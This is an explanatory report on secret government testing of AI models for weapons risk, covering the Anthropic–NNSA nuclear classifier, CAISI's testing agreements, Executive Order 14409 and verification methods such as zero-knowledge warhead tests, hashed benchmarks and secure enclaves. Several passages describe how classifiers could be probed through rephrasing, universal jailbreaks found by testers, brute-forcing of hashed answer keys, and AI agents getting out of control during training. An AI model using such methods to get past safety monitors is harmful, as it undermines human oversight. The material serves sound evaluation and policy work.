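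The police can act on that warning by guarding the hospitals, but they cannot judge how good it is because they do not know whether it rests on one boastful phone call or on five independent reports. Anthropic is in much the same position with NNSA's list. The company also builds the list into a system that automatically applies it to a large number of conversations, so any gap in the list recurs each time the system uses it.

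Anthropic cannot tell whether NNSA withheld any indicators, or which ones. Any withheld indicators may well be the most useful, because a very specific warning sign is more likely to point to a secret. Withholding them would not lower the published detection rate if Anthropic generated its test prompts only from examples that NNSA could share. Suppose that 80 per cent of dangerous conversations match the shared indicators and that the classifier catches 94.8 per cent of these. If it catches only 20 per cent of the rest, the true detection rate is 0.8 × 94.8 + 0.2 × 20, or about 80 per cent, but the test would still give 94.8 per cent.

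Company staff also do not learn why each indicator is on the list. They could use general knowledge to recognise talk about the Middle East as harmless. But if the classifier flags a technical exchange between two apparent engineers, staff who do not know why a phrase is listed will struggle to tell whether its use is innocent. They may report too much or learn to ignore the flag.

NNSA could reduce the first problem by testing the classifier on secret prompts in its own secure environment and sending back only a score. Anthropic would learn that the classifier had a gap without learning where it was. The agency would have to limit the number of tests, because a company could work out what the secret prompts contained by submitting many slightly different classifiers and comparing their scores. Cryptographers are working on stricter ways to check a claim while hiding the evidence. For now,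 a single score from NNSA is simpler, but Anthropic has to trust the agency's choice of prompts.

The classifier can leak information too. If Claude refused every conversation that the classifier flagged, a user could work out what the indicators cover by trying many phrasings. Silently flagging conversations for later review reveals much less to the user, but the user may get an answer before anyone intervenes.

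### Adoption and outside checks

Anthropic hoped that other developers would copy the arrangement. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may be easy to implement, but a company would still have to tune the classifier on its own traffic and pay people to review the flags. The approach would not work for open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies.

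No other developer appears to have announced a classifier based on NNSA's indicators. Frontier Model Forum's January *Research Update* (2026) links to Anthropic's work as an example of a safeguard but names no other company that uses it. Some companies may have adopted it without announcing it, since the Forum warns on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page that publications on this subject can create hazards and promises expert review before any release.

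OpenAI would be an obvious candidate. It wrote in its published safety assessment of o1 that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, that this limited its tests of nuclear risk, and that a full evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement. A year after o1's release, OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) described close work with NNSA's laboratories but did not mention a nuclear classifier. The company had put reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos for the laboratories' researchers, and had worked with Los Alamos on tests of how scientists can safely use AI in biology laboratories.

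The Forum has tried another way around secrecy by asking questions that depend less on weapon design. It held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation in 2025 on whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a civilian plant. The experts considered access to high-quality material a bigger obstacle for an attacker than knowledge. If they are right, a classifier that looks for conversations about weapons development addresses only part of the problem. Someone planning a theft might ask about shift patterns, lorry routes and building layouts without ever mentioning a weapon.

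Shifting the focus to the security of nuclear plants and materials only partly avoids the secrecy problem. The Frontier Model Forum writes that this focus can "effectively" avoid the need for highly classified information, but later in the same document it describes restricted information about security procedures and weak points as a significant barrier to designing tests. A shareable list of indicators might help here too, and plant operators or their regulators would be better placed than weapons designers to write it.

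Nobody outside the partnership appears to have checked the classifier's results. NNSA helped validate the labels, which makes the results more credible than a company's claim alone, but the agency also helped build the tool and has an interest in the project's success. Laboratory scientists who had no part in the work could provide a more convincing check by writing new prompts, including disguised requests and innocent ones that are hard to classify. They could publish the number of false positives and false negatives while keeping the prompts secret.

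The partnership ran into political trouble in late February 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reports. The company had refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, quotes an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Relations with the government have since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a $150 million commitment to the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy science programme, and also a discount for government customers, according to its *Partnerships* page. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have said whether the joint nuclear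 work continues.

Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA, but it cannot properly update the indicators on its own. NNSA based them on tests of Claude models that are now obsolete. People can now give a model long tasks with many steps, and a dangerous one may look different from the conversations the testers had in 2024. Only someone with access to the classified information can judge whether the indicators still cover such tasks.

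## Government testing of AI models in classified settings

AI companies let government specialists examine their models, often before public release, and NNSA's tests of Claude are one example. These arrangements do not settle who else learns the results, and American officials published less about these tests as 2026 went on.

### How a developer hands over a model

The company and the agency first agree on who may use the model, for what purpose and for how long. In the simplest arrangement, evaluators send questions to the model on the company's servers, much as a customer would. For secret tests, such as NNSA's, the company has to put a copy of the model on computers inside a secure facility so that its staff cannot read the questions. The company then depends on officials to protect the model's weights, which are among its most valuable trade secrets.

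Developers frequently supply versions of their models with "reduced or removed safeguards", according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Suppose evaluators ask 100 questions about a chemical hazard and the ordinary model refuses 95. They can grade only five answers, so they learn very little about the model's knowledge. With the safeguards removed, they can grade all 100. They can then test how hard it is to get round the ordinary version's refusals. Both results matter because safeguards can fail and someone could steal the weights.

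Grading is harder when the model is an agent carrying out a long task in many steps. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a huge mistake along the way (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). To catch such mistakes, evaluators need the full record of the agent's steps. In a classified test that record may be secret, so the developer may receive a score without the evidence that would explain it.

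### CAISI and its partners

The main civilian body for this work is a small office inside NIST that began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Officials later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and recently renamed it again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

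CAISI is too small to employ its own weapons designers, so it convenes specialists from across the government in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). When the taskforce started in November 2024, its members came from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Members can take part in tests and comment on the results. A company that deals with CAISI can therefore reach nuclear, chemical and biological specialists without negotiating with each agency.

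On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing their models before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the models will be tested in classified environments, but NIST wrote only that the agreements "support" such testing, so it is unclear how much takes place.

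CAISI also announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The number shows that companies cooperate regularly, but not how well the tests cover CBRN risk. CAISI gave no breakdown by subject, developer or level of secrecy, and the total counts a short cyber test the same as a thorough study of weapons knowledge.

### What system cards and the British institute disclose

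Most of what the public learns about government CBRN tests comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Developers choose what to include in them. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic wrote that it left nuclear and radiological testing to NNSA, which shared only high-level metrics and guidance with the company. Anthropic also wrote that it did not publish the results, so readers of the card could not tell how well the model had done.

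Developers have disclosed more about biological safeguards. In its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found several universal jailbreaks, which are methods of bypassing a model's refusals on a wide range of questions. A jailbreak is easier to discuss in public than a weapons fact because the company can fix it before disclosing it. Developers' system cards therefore contain more about faults they have already fixed than about the weapons information their models can provide.

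In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for the new federal review, and he called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the review's results or disclose that a company took part.

The British institute publishes more under its own name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pools results from many models without naming them. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to get round the biological safeguards rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. These figures show the general trend and give little help to someone choosing a model to misuse, but a customer or regulator cannot use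 them to assess a particular product. The institute and its American counterpart have shown that they can also release findings on named models. In late 2024 they published joint results, including biological ones, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

| Testing arrangement | Subject | What the developer receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA's tests of Claude | Nuclear and radiological | High-level metrics and guidance | News that the tests took place |
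| CAISI's agreements | National security risks in general | Findings, to help with voluntary improvements | A count of evaluations; reports on some models until mid-2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Chemical, biological, cyber and other risks | Details of weaknesses | Pooled trends and some reports on named models |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber only | Assessments "as appropriate" | Nothing that the order requires |

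The company Scale AI published the overall results of DualChem, a chemistry test it developed with CAISI, but withheld the test data so that developers could not train their models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale has run it on about 30 frontier models. Models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best about 67 per cent. They usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous.

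With 600 questions, a score of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the gap between typical and leading models is probably real. The scores do not measure uplift, however, because nobody compared people with and without access to a model. DualChem shows that evaluators can withhold a test from developers without classifying it.

### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a secret evaluation of AI models for cyber capability, such as skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order does not cover chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It matters for CBRN work because officials could copy the evaluation's design, and because the order has already changed what the civilian testers may publish.

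The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, NSA and the government's civilian cyber agency 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of NSA decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, after consulting other officials.

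Developers may then take part in a voluntary framework. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the company and the government choose together. Under the order, the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, although press accounts often describe it as 30 days before release. The access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and use. The order also provides that none of this may be read as a compulsory licence.

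Officials are to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not define "as appropriate", and a standard clause at the end prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so an independent researcher whose request for an assessment goes unanswered has no remedy under it. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy expects participating companies to learn their own scores, but warns that staff without clearances may not see them (Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*).

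The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the voluntary system could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short. A short review would probably be a bigger problem for CBRN testing than for cyber testing. A cyber evaluator can run an attack on a test network and see within hours whether it works, while a biologist may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether a model's advice helps a novice.

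### The halt in public reports

In April, CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, left within days of starting the job after the White House asked him to resign, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements while they finished the order, but the text is still on a press-release site.

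The Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. The sources described a struggle over who controls model testing, in which OpenAI argued for preserving CAISI's powers. CAISI continued testing models internally.

The framework was ready by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

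The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom-of-information law and sued to get it (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government produced 132 pages in September. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who received them from the group, officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides then reached an agreement in the case, but Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

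On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The head of NIST was filling in as CAISI's director, because the one appointed after April had resigned within months. Critics feared the White House might alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. So far there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change without published findings.

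On 24 November the centre did ask for public comments on a draft about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" is the administration's term "super intelligence". Comments are open until 22 February. The draft is useful to civilian CBRN researchers because they can criticise the method without access to classified information. But it is guidance on how to run a test, so it doesn't replace the reports that officials stopped in June, which gave results for particular models.

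### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Hickok, who opposes the order's secrecy, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. The case for secrecy is stronger for CBRN tests, because the questions and answer key can themselves reveal weapon secrets. A published score might also help someone planning a poisoning choose which model to use.

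Secrecy also keeps developers from seeing the test. If a test circulates widely, models can learn the answers and score higher without becoming more capable. This is a good reason to hide the questions from everyone outside the evaluating team, but not to hide the threshold or the general method. DualChem keeps its questions hidden without a security classification.

A columnist in Semafor's *View* offers a different reason for calm. He agrees that secret car-safety tests would not inspire confidence, but argues that AI testing is too immature for the government to have much worth hiding. In his view, the framework mainly gives officials early access to new capabilities, including offensive cyber capabilities they would keep private anyway. But if AI testing is that immature, there is a stronger case for letting more people look for mistakes.

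Some serious mistakes do not depend on secret facts. Suppose officials call a model dangerous if it completes at least half of the tasks in a test. A model that would complete 40 per cent of such tasks in the long run should fall below that threshold. But it would reach the threshold by chance about 24 per cent of the time on a test of 20 tasks, and about 3 per cent of the time on a test of 100. A statistician could point this out if officials published the threshold and the number of tasks, which would not reveal what the tasks are. The National Academies' criticism of the bioterrorism risk assessment also concerned mistakes that did not depend on secret facts.

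Publication also brings in critics with other kinds of experience. In mid-October NIST, NSA and the civilian cyber agency published guidance on handling incidents in which AI agents get out of control during training or testing. An executive of a security company soon argued in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance overlooked the outside organisations that agents had harmed. He also pointed out that the monitoring it recommends leaves out the accounts and access permissions that agents use. He has services to sell, but readers can check his point against the document. Nobody outside the government can check claims about the classified framework in this way.

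A workable compromise would be to publish the thresholds and keep the test methods secret, as De Mooy (2026) proposes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. She points out that export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published limits for encryption and computing hardware, so companies knew when the rules applied to them, but kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in an encryption key, while a developer needs a test to tell whether its model "can automate a cyberattack". A precise threshold might also reveal which capability officials fear. Even so, agencies could publish the number of tasks, the pass mark, the time allowed and how many models they had assessed. For CBRN risk, they could add the general category of each task, such as planning or troubleshooting, without naming an agent or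 a weapon component.

### FFRDCs as independent assessors

Outside review could catch errors without opening the tests to the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research and development centers to assess the evaluation standards. Cleared officials would keep the final decision, as they do in the government's programme for approving cloud services.

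The proposal names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity, already have cleared staff and secure buildings, and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Private evaluators are less independent, since the Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can limit their access or stop using them.

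However, the centers would be independent of the companies but not of the government. The Federation counts their existing relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage, but these relationships are also the plan's main weakness. NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' center. If the center's staff found that an NSA test was wrong, they would have to say so to the agency that pays them, and JASON's history shows the risk of displeasing a sponsor.

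The centers could still improve the tests. A second team with clearances could rerun a sample of them, check the grading and find statistical errors, and most of its members' careers would not depend on the results. The centers would do less to build public trust, because their reports might be as secret as the benchmark. The assessors would also have to check the standards well before a model arrived to avoid using up the 30 days.

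The plan would be stronger if an agency other than NSA chose and paid the assessors, the contract guaranteed an unclassified summary, and the assessors could report disagreements to Congress. For CBRN tests, a nuclear weapons laboratory would be a better assessor than any of the four, if it had not helped write the test. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation also called for a body to accredit and fund evaluators, but that body would suit unclassified testing better.

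### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

All these arrangements are voluntary, so they depend on companies being willing to hand over their models. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how disagreement about military use can threaten that willingness.

Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and officials used Claude on classified networks. The Pentagon then asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic defended its bans on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons by arguing that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defence officials replied that the law already limits what they may do, and that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful operations.

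Each side had a reasonable concern. A commander cannot rely on a tool that its maker might withdraw in a crisis, and a company has reason to avoid uses it thinks are unsafe for its product. But the two sides had no agreed way to settle the question, and the government escalated. In February, the president ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with defence contractors. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

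The dispute was about use rather than testing, and some cooperation on testing survived it. Semafor reported that the White House discussed its evaluation framework with Anthropic as well as OpenAI. But the dispute also did damage outside the Pentagon, as the Energy Department's contract review showed. According to the Wall Street Journal report, some officials believed the dispute led to the removal of CAISI's director in April.

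Anthropic also had a later reason to doubt how voluntary the system was. De Mooy recounts that during the eight weeks when officials were writing the framework, the government used an export-control order to shut down the company's frontier models for 19 days. The Congressional Research Service links that action to a model's advanced cyber capabilities, so it may not have been part of the quarrel. Still, a company that saw the shutdown might hesitate to show officials its most capable model early.

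Executive Order 14409 makes it harder to separate testing from operational use, because NSA would assess the models and could also use them. Three days after signing it, the president directed national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A version without safeguards is useful for testing but would also be useful in an offensive operation. A developer could reasonably ask for a contract that limits evaluators to testing, requires them to delete the model when the testing period ends, and requires a separate agreement for any operational use.

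The order leaves room for such terms because it lists "use" among the conditions on access. But the framework is secret, so a smaller developer deciding whether to take part cannot find out what terms OpenAI or Anthropic obtained.

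## Proving a claim without revealing the secret behind it

Nuclear inspectors faced the problem of two-sided secrecy long before AI evaluators did. A country that has promised to dismantle a warhead wants to prove that a sealed container holds a real one, but it cannot let foreigners look inside. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons may not help non-nuclear states to make them, so inspectors from non-nuclear states must not learn the design even if the host is willing to show it. Physicists have found ways to check one fact about an object while hiding the rest, and computer scientists are applying similar ideas to AI models and secret tests.

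### The information barrier

An information barrier is a device that sits between a radiation detector and the inspector. It compares the measurement with criteria that both sides agreed on in advance and shows only pass or fail.

In 2007, Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier, a device that checks what is in a container without revealing the measurements. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) wrote in a paper for a treaty conference that this was the first time a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them had tried to collaborate in this field. They built two prototypes to a joint design, one at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and one at Norwegian laboratories. A detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from a container, and software checks whether they match the declared radioactive material. The device shows a green light if the material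 is there and a red light if it is absent or there is too little of it, then deletes the data.

The two countries tried the prototypes in June 2009 in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the hosts from nuclear-armed "Torland" and British specialists the inspectors from "Luvania". The mock bomb contained cobalt-60, a common radioactive source, so nobody could learn anything about a real weapon.

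The inspectors could view the mock bomb, have it measured, and read documents about it. During the several-day dismantlement, they saw the key component only in sealed containers at agreed points. They checked the rooms for hidden radioactive material before and after the dismantlement. They also added glitter in glue to each seal and photographed the random pattern, so they would notice if a seal had been replaced. The hosts saw almost everything the inspectors did. The hosts took away phones and watches, issued numbered notepads and read the notes, and had their own staff make every measurement while the inspectors watched.

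Both prototypes worked, but the exercise left out a large part of the problem, which is checking that the equipment is genuine. The hosts supplied everything used in the high-security area, and a rigged box could show a green light for anything. The joint design offered some protection, because the hosts could replace any module at the inspectors' request and let them take the old one apart. But after a measurement, inspectors could not examine the module that processes the data and decides which light comes on, presumably because it had handled secret readings. They could examine all the others.

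Trust broke down more openly in December 2010, when the countries reversed roles at the Atomic Weapons Establishment. The British hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. They did not give the Norwegian inspectors plans of the building or discuss how the containers were made. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that, as a result, the inspectors could not judge whether their seals and detector would work on the containers, and could not rule out that the hosts would "spoof" the measurement. They left with an incomplete understanding of the site.

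The inspectors' trouble came from facts about the surroundings, not from the secret inside the container. Some of those facts had little to do with weapon design. The two governments later suggested that a host could share some details of a site's physical protection in confidence, then change its security arrangements to compensate. An American–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 had similar difficulties. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that participants' confidence in the process was easy to disrupt.

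In 2012 Britain and Norway tested their device on real plutonium, measuring samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland with European inspectors present. The device checked whether the ratio of two forms of plutonium was above an agreed threshold without showing the exact ratio, which a host might regard as secret. After improvements, it could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory.

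The light is harder to interpret in the field. A red light might mean that the host is cheating, that the container absorbs too much radiation, or that the material is close to the threshold, and the inspector cannot look at the data to find out which. The work later included the United States and Sweden, and a separate partnership brought in more than 25 states. A British presentation by Chambers (2020), in *Non Proliferation Nuclear Forensics*, still listed trust in equipment among the main challenges.

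### A warhead test that never records the secret

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it. The host has to be sure that the device does not leak the secret, and the inspector has to be sure that it reports the result correctly. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that barriers make inspection systems more complex and both kinds of assurance hard to get. They propose a test that never records the secret.

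A zero-knowledge proof, an idea from cryptography, lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs for digital problems in the 1980s, according to Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015). The warhead version uses physical objects and compares a test item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

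If a beam of neutrons passes through a warhead, the number that reach each detector on the far side depends on what is in the way. The counts together form a picture of the inside, much like an X-ray. The host hides the picture by loading the detectors in advance with its negative:

1. The two sides agree on a number N, which every detector should show at the end. Suppose N is 5,000.
2. The host prepares two sets of detectors in secret, one for each item. If a genuine warhead would add 3,200 counts at one position, the host preloads that detector with 1,800. If it would add 1,400 at a denser spot, the host preloads 3,600.
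3. The inspector chooses at random which set to use on which item.
4. The two sides expose both items to the same quantity of neutrons.
5. The inspector reads the totals. If both items are genuine, every detector shows about 5,000 and the picture is blank.

The detectors can be tubes of gel in which passing neutrons leave visible bubbles. Bubbles from the preload look the same as bubbles from the test, so nobody can tell them apart afterwards. The inspector must not see a detector between the preload and the test, because anyone who knew that it started with 1,800 bubbles could subtract them from the final count and learn how many the test added.

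Counts of this kind vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the expected number. For 5,000 that is about 71, so most totals for a genuine warhead fall within about 140 of N. A fake that lets through 2,900 neutrons instead of 3,200 would give a total of 4,700. Chance alone would produce a shortfall of 300, which is more than four standard deviations, at a given detector about once in 90,000 tests. If someone had removed material from the warhead, more neutrons would usually get through, and the inspector would see a surplus. With 400 detectors, the probability that at least one falls 300 short of N by chance rises to roughly one in 200, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure.

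Chance variation in the counts could itself reveal the secret. If the host preloaded exactly 1,800 every time, only the 3,200 new counts would vary, with a standard deviation of about 57. An inspector who repeated the test often enough could calculate the 3,200 from that standard deviation. The preload must therefore vary at random too, as a natural count with an average of 1,800 would. The total then has a standard deviation of about 71 at every position, whatever is inside the warhead.

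A dishonest host could prepare one set of detectors to match a fake. The deception works only if the inspector happens to use that set on the fake, which is a one-in-two chance. If the inspector uses it on the reference warhead instead, both pictures come out wrong. With fresh detectors each round, the host's chance of going undetected for five rounds is 1 in 2⁵, or about 3 per cent. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector's confidence as 50 per cent after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth.

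The secrecy holds only when the items match. A fake produces a picture of how it differs from a genuine warhead, which gives the host another reason not to cheat. But an honest host who places a warhead slightly crooked might also reveal something about its edges.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) provided the first evidence in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. In their computer simulations, inspectors could detect missing material very reliably while learning nothing about a genuine item. In a later paper, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, they acknowledged that no one had yet demonstrated a practical system that ruled out snooping.

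Specialists at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked through the protocol in a tabletop exercise in September 2014. In a review of the idea, Sandia National Laboratories (2015) warned that the sides would have to keep track of the reference warhead between inspections. If the host replaced it with a fake, every matching fake would pass. Inspectors might initially take the reference from a deployed missile, since a country is unlikely to deploy fakes, but somebody would then have to guard it for years. The reviewers thought that choosing detectors at the last minute could be valuable in any inspection system.

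A Princeton team led by Sébastien Philippe later used the approach in a laboratory to compare arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes without revealing their structure, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. ZME Science describes a related method in which the host makes a filter that is the exact complement of the warhead, so that a genuine warhead again gives a blank image. Neither method appears to have been publicly tested on a real warhead.

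### Publishing a test without its answers

AI evaluators have a problem that inspectors do not. They want to publish tests on dangerous subjects so that any developer can use them, but the answer keys would guide anyone who wanted to cause harm.

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) suggests publishing questions with their answers as cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a text into a string of characters from which it is practically impossible to recover the text. Websites store passwords this way. A developer would ask a model a question, hash its answer and check whether the result matched the published hash.

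Even the organiser of the test doesn't need to see the answers. Each expert writes questions and hashes each answer together with the text of its question, so that attackers cannot prepare one table of hashes for the whole test. The organiser then sends the questions to the other experts, who answer them and hash their answers in the same way. A question stays in the test only if enough experts answered it and their hashes match.

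The method works only for questions with one short, standard answer, because even "Canberra" and "canberra" give completely different hashes. Evaluators could not use it to grade a plan or advice on troubleshooting laboratory work, although such help probably matters more for uplift than a single fact does.

Short answers are also easy to guess. An attacker can hash "yes" and "no" and see which matches. For longer lists of candidates, Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hash function, set to allow about one guess a minute on one core of an ordinary 2023 processor. Trying 10,000 chemical names would take a week on one core, or less than two hours on 100. A language model can shorten the search by ranking the candidates. If the right name is among its 50 best guesses, one core will find it within an hour, even if the model would have failed the test on its first attempt. The protection therefore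 weakens as models improve, and Bricman offers no remedy beyond the slow function and the added question text.

Guessing would be a particular problem for classified subjects. A matching hash confirms that a guess is right, and weapons scientists may not confirm guesses for uncleared researchers. A weapons agency could therefore hardly publish a hashed answer key on weapon design, even using a hash function that is slow to compute.

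Bricman also notes that the questions remain readable and might draw attention to a dangerous topic. The organiser could hide the important questions among decoys, but if only 10 per cent were important, a model could score 90 per cent and get every important one wrong. Bricman's other concern is that developers could misreport their scores. The method is therefore most useful to a developer that wants to know what its own model can do. No one appears to have published a hashed benchmark on CBRN weapons.

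### Running a secret test on a private model

A secure enclave deals with both the guessing and the false reporting, because the questions and answers can stay private and the evaluator can receive the results directly. It also protects the model's weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). In an ordinary test, either the developer has to give the evaluator the weights or the evaluator has to give the developer the questions.

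An enclave is a protected part of a computer in which the hardware encrypts everything held in memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign a hash of the software that is running. Before sending anything, each side checks that this hash matches the software it has agreed to, because any change to the software would change the hash. The computer's owner and the chip's manufacturer could probably defeat the protection together, so users have to trust them not to collude.

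To run a test, one side starts the enclave. Starting it gives that side the power to switch it off, but no other privilege. The two sides may exchange mock versions of the model and the questions so that they can write compatible code. Each side then uploads its real material encrypted, and reviews and approves the code that will run. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen, and shuts down.

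Reviewing the code is essential, because a "test" could print out the weights. But the code may also contain trade secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for such tests, lets each side hide parts of its code if a program confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations. For example, multiplying two tables of numbers is acceptable because it cannot send data out of the enclave.

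In 2024 OpenMined tried an early version with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that GPT-2, which anyone can download, stood in for the secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the secret test. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the rest preparing the test and agreeing to it.

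CAISI, the American government's civilian testing centre, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) mentions national security as one reason a model, dataset or benchmark might have to stay confidential. The announcement describes only planned research, and the partners do not appear to have published any results since.

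The first trial with real secrets on both sides took place in August 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model well behind the company's best by then. The evaluator was AVERI, a non-profit founded by a former OpenAI researcher to promote outside audits, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports. AVERI used prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had held back and no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own secret prompts on harmful content.

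According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators never saw the weights and Google never saw the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff graded the responses from their test. The partners published no scores, so the trial provides evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

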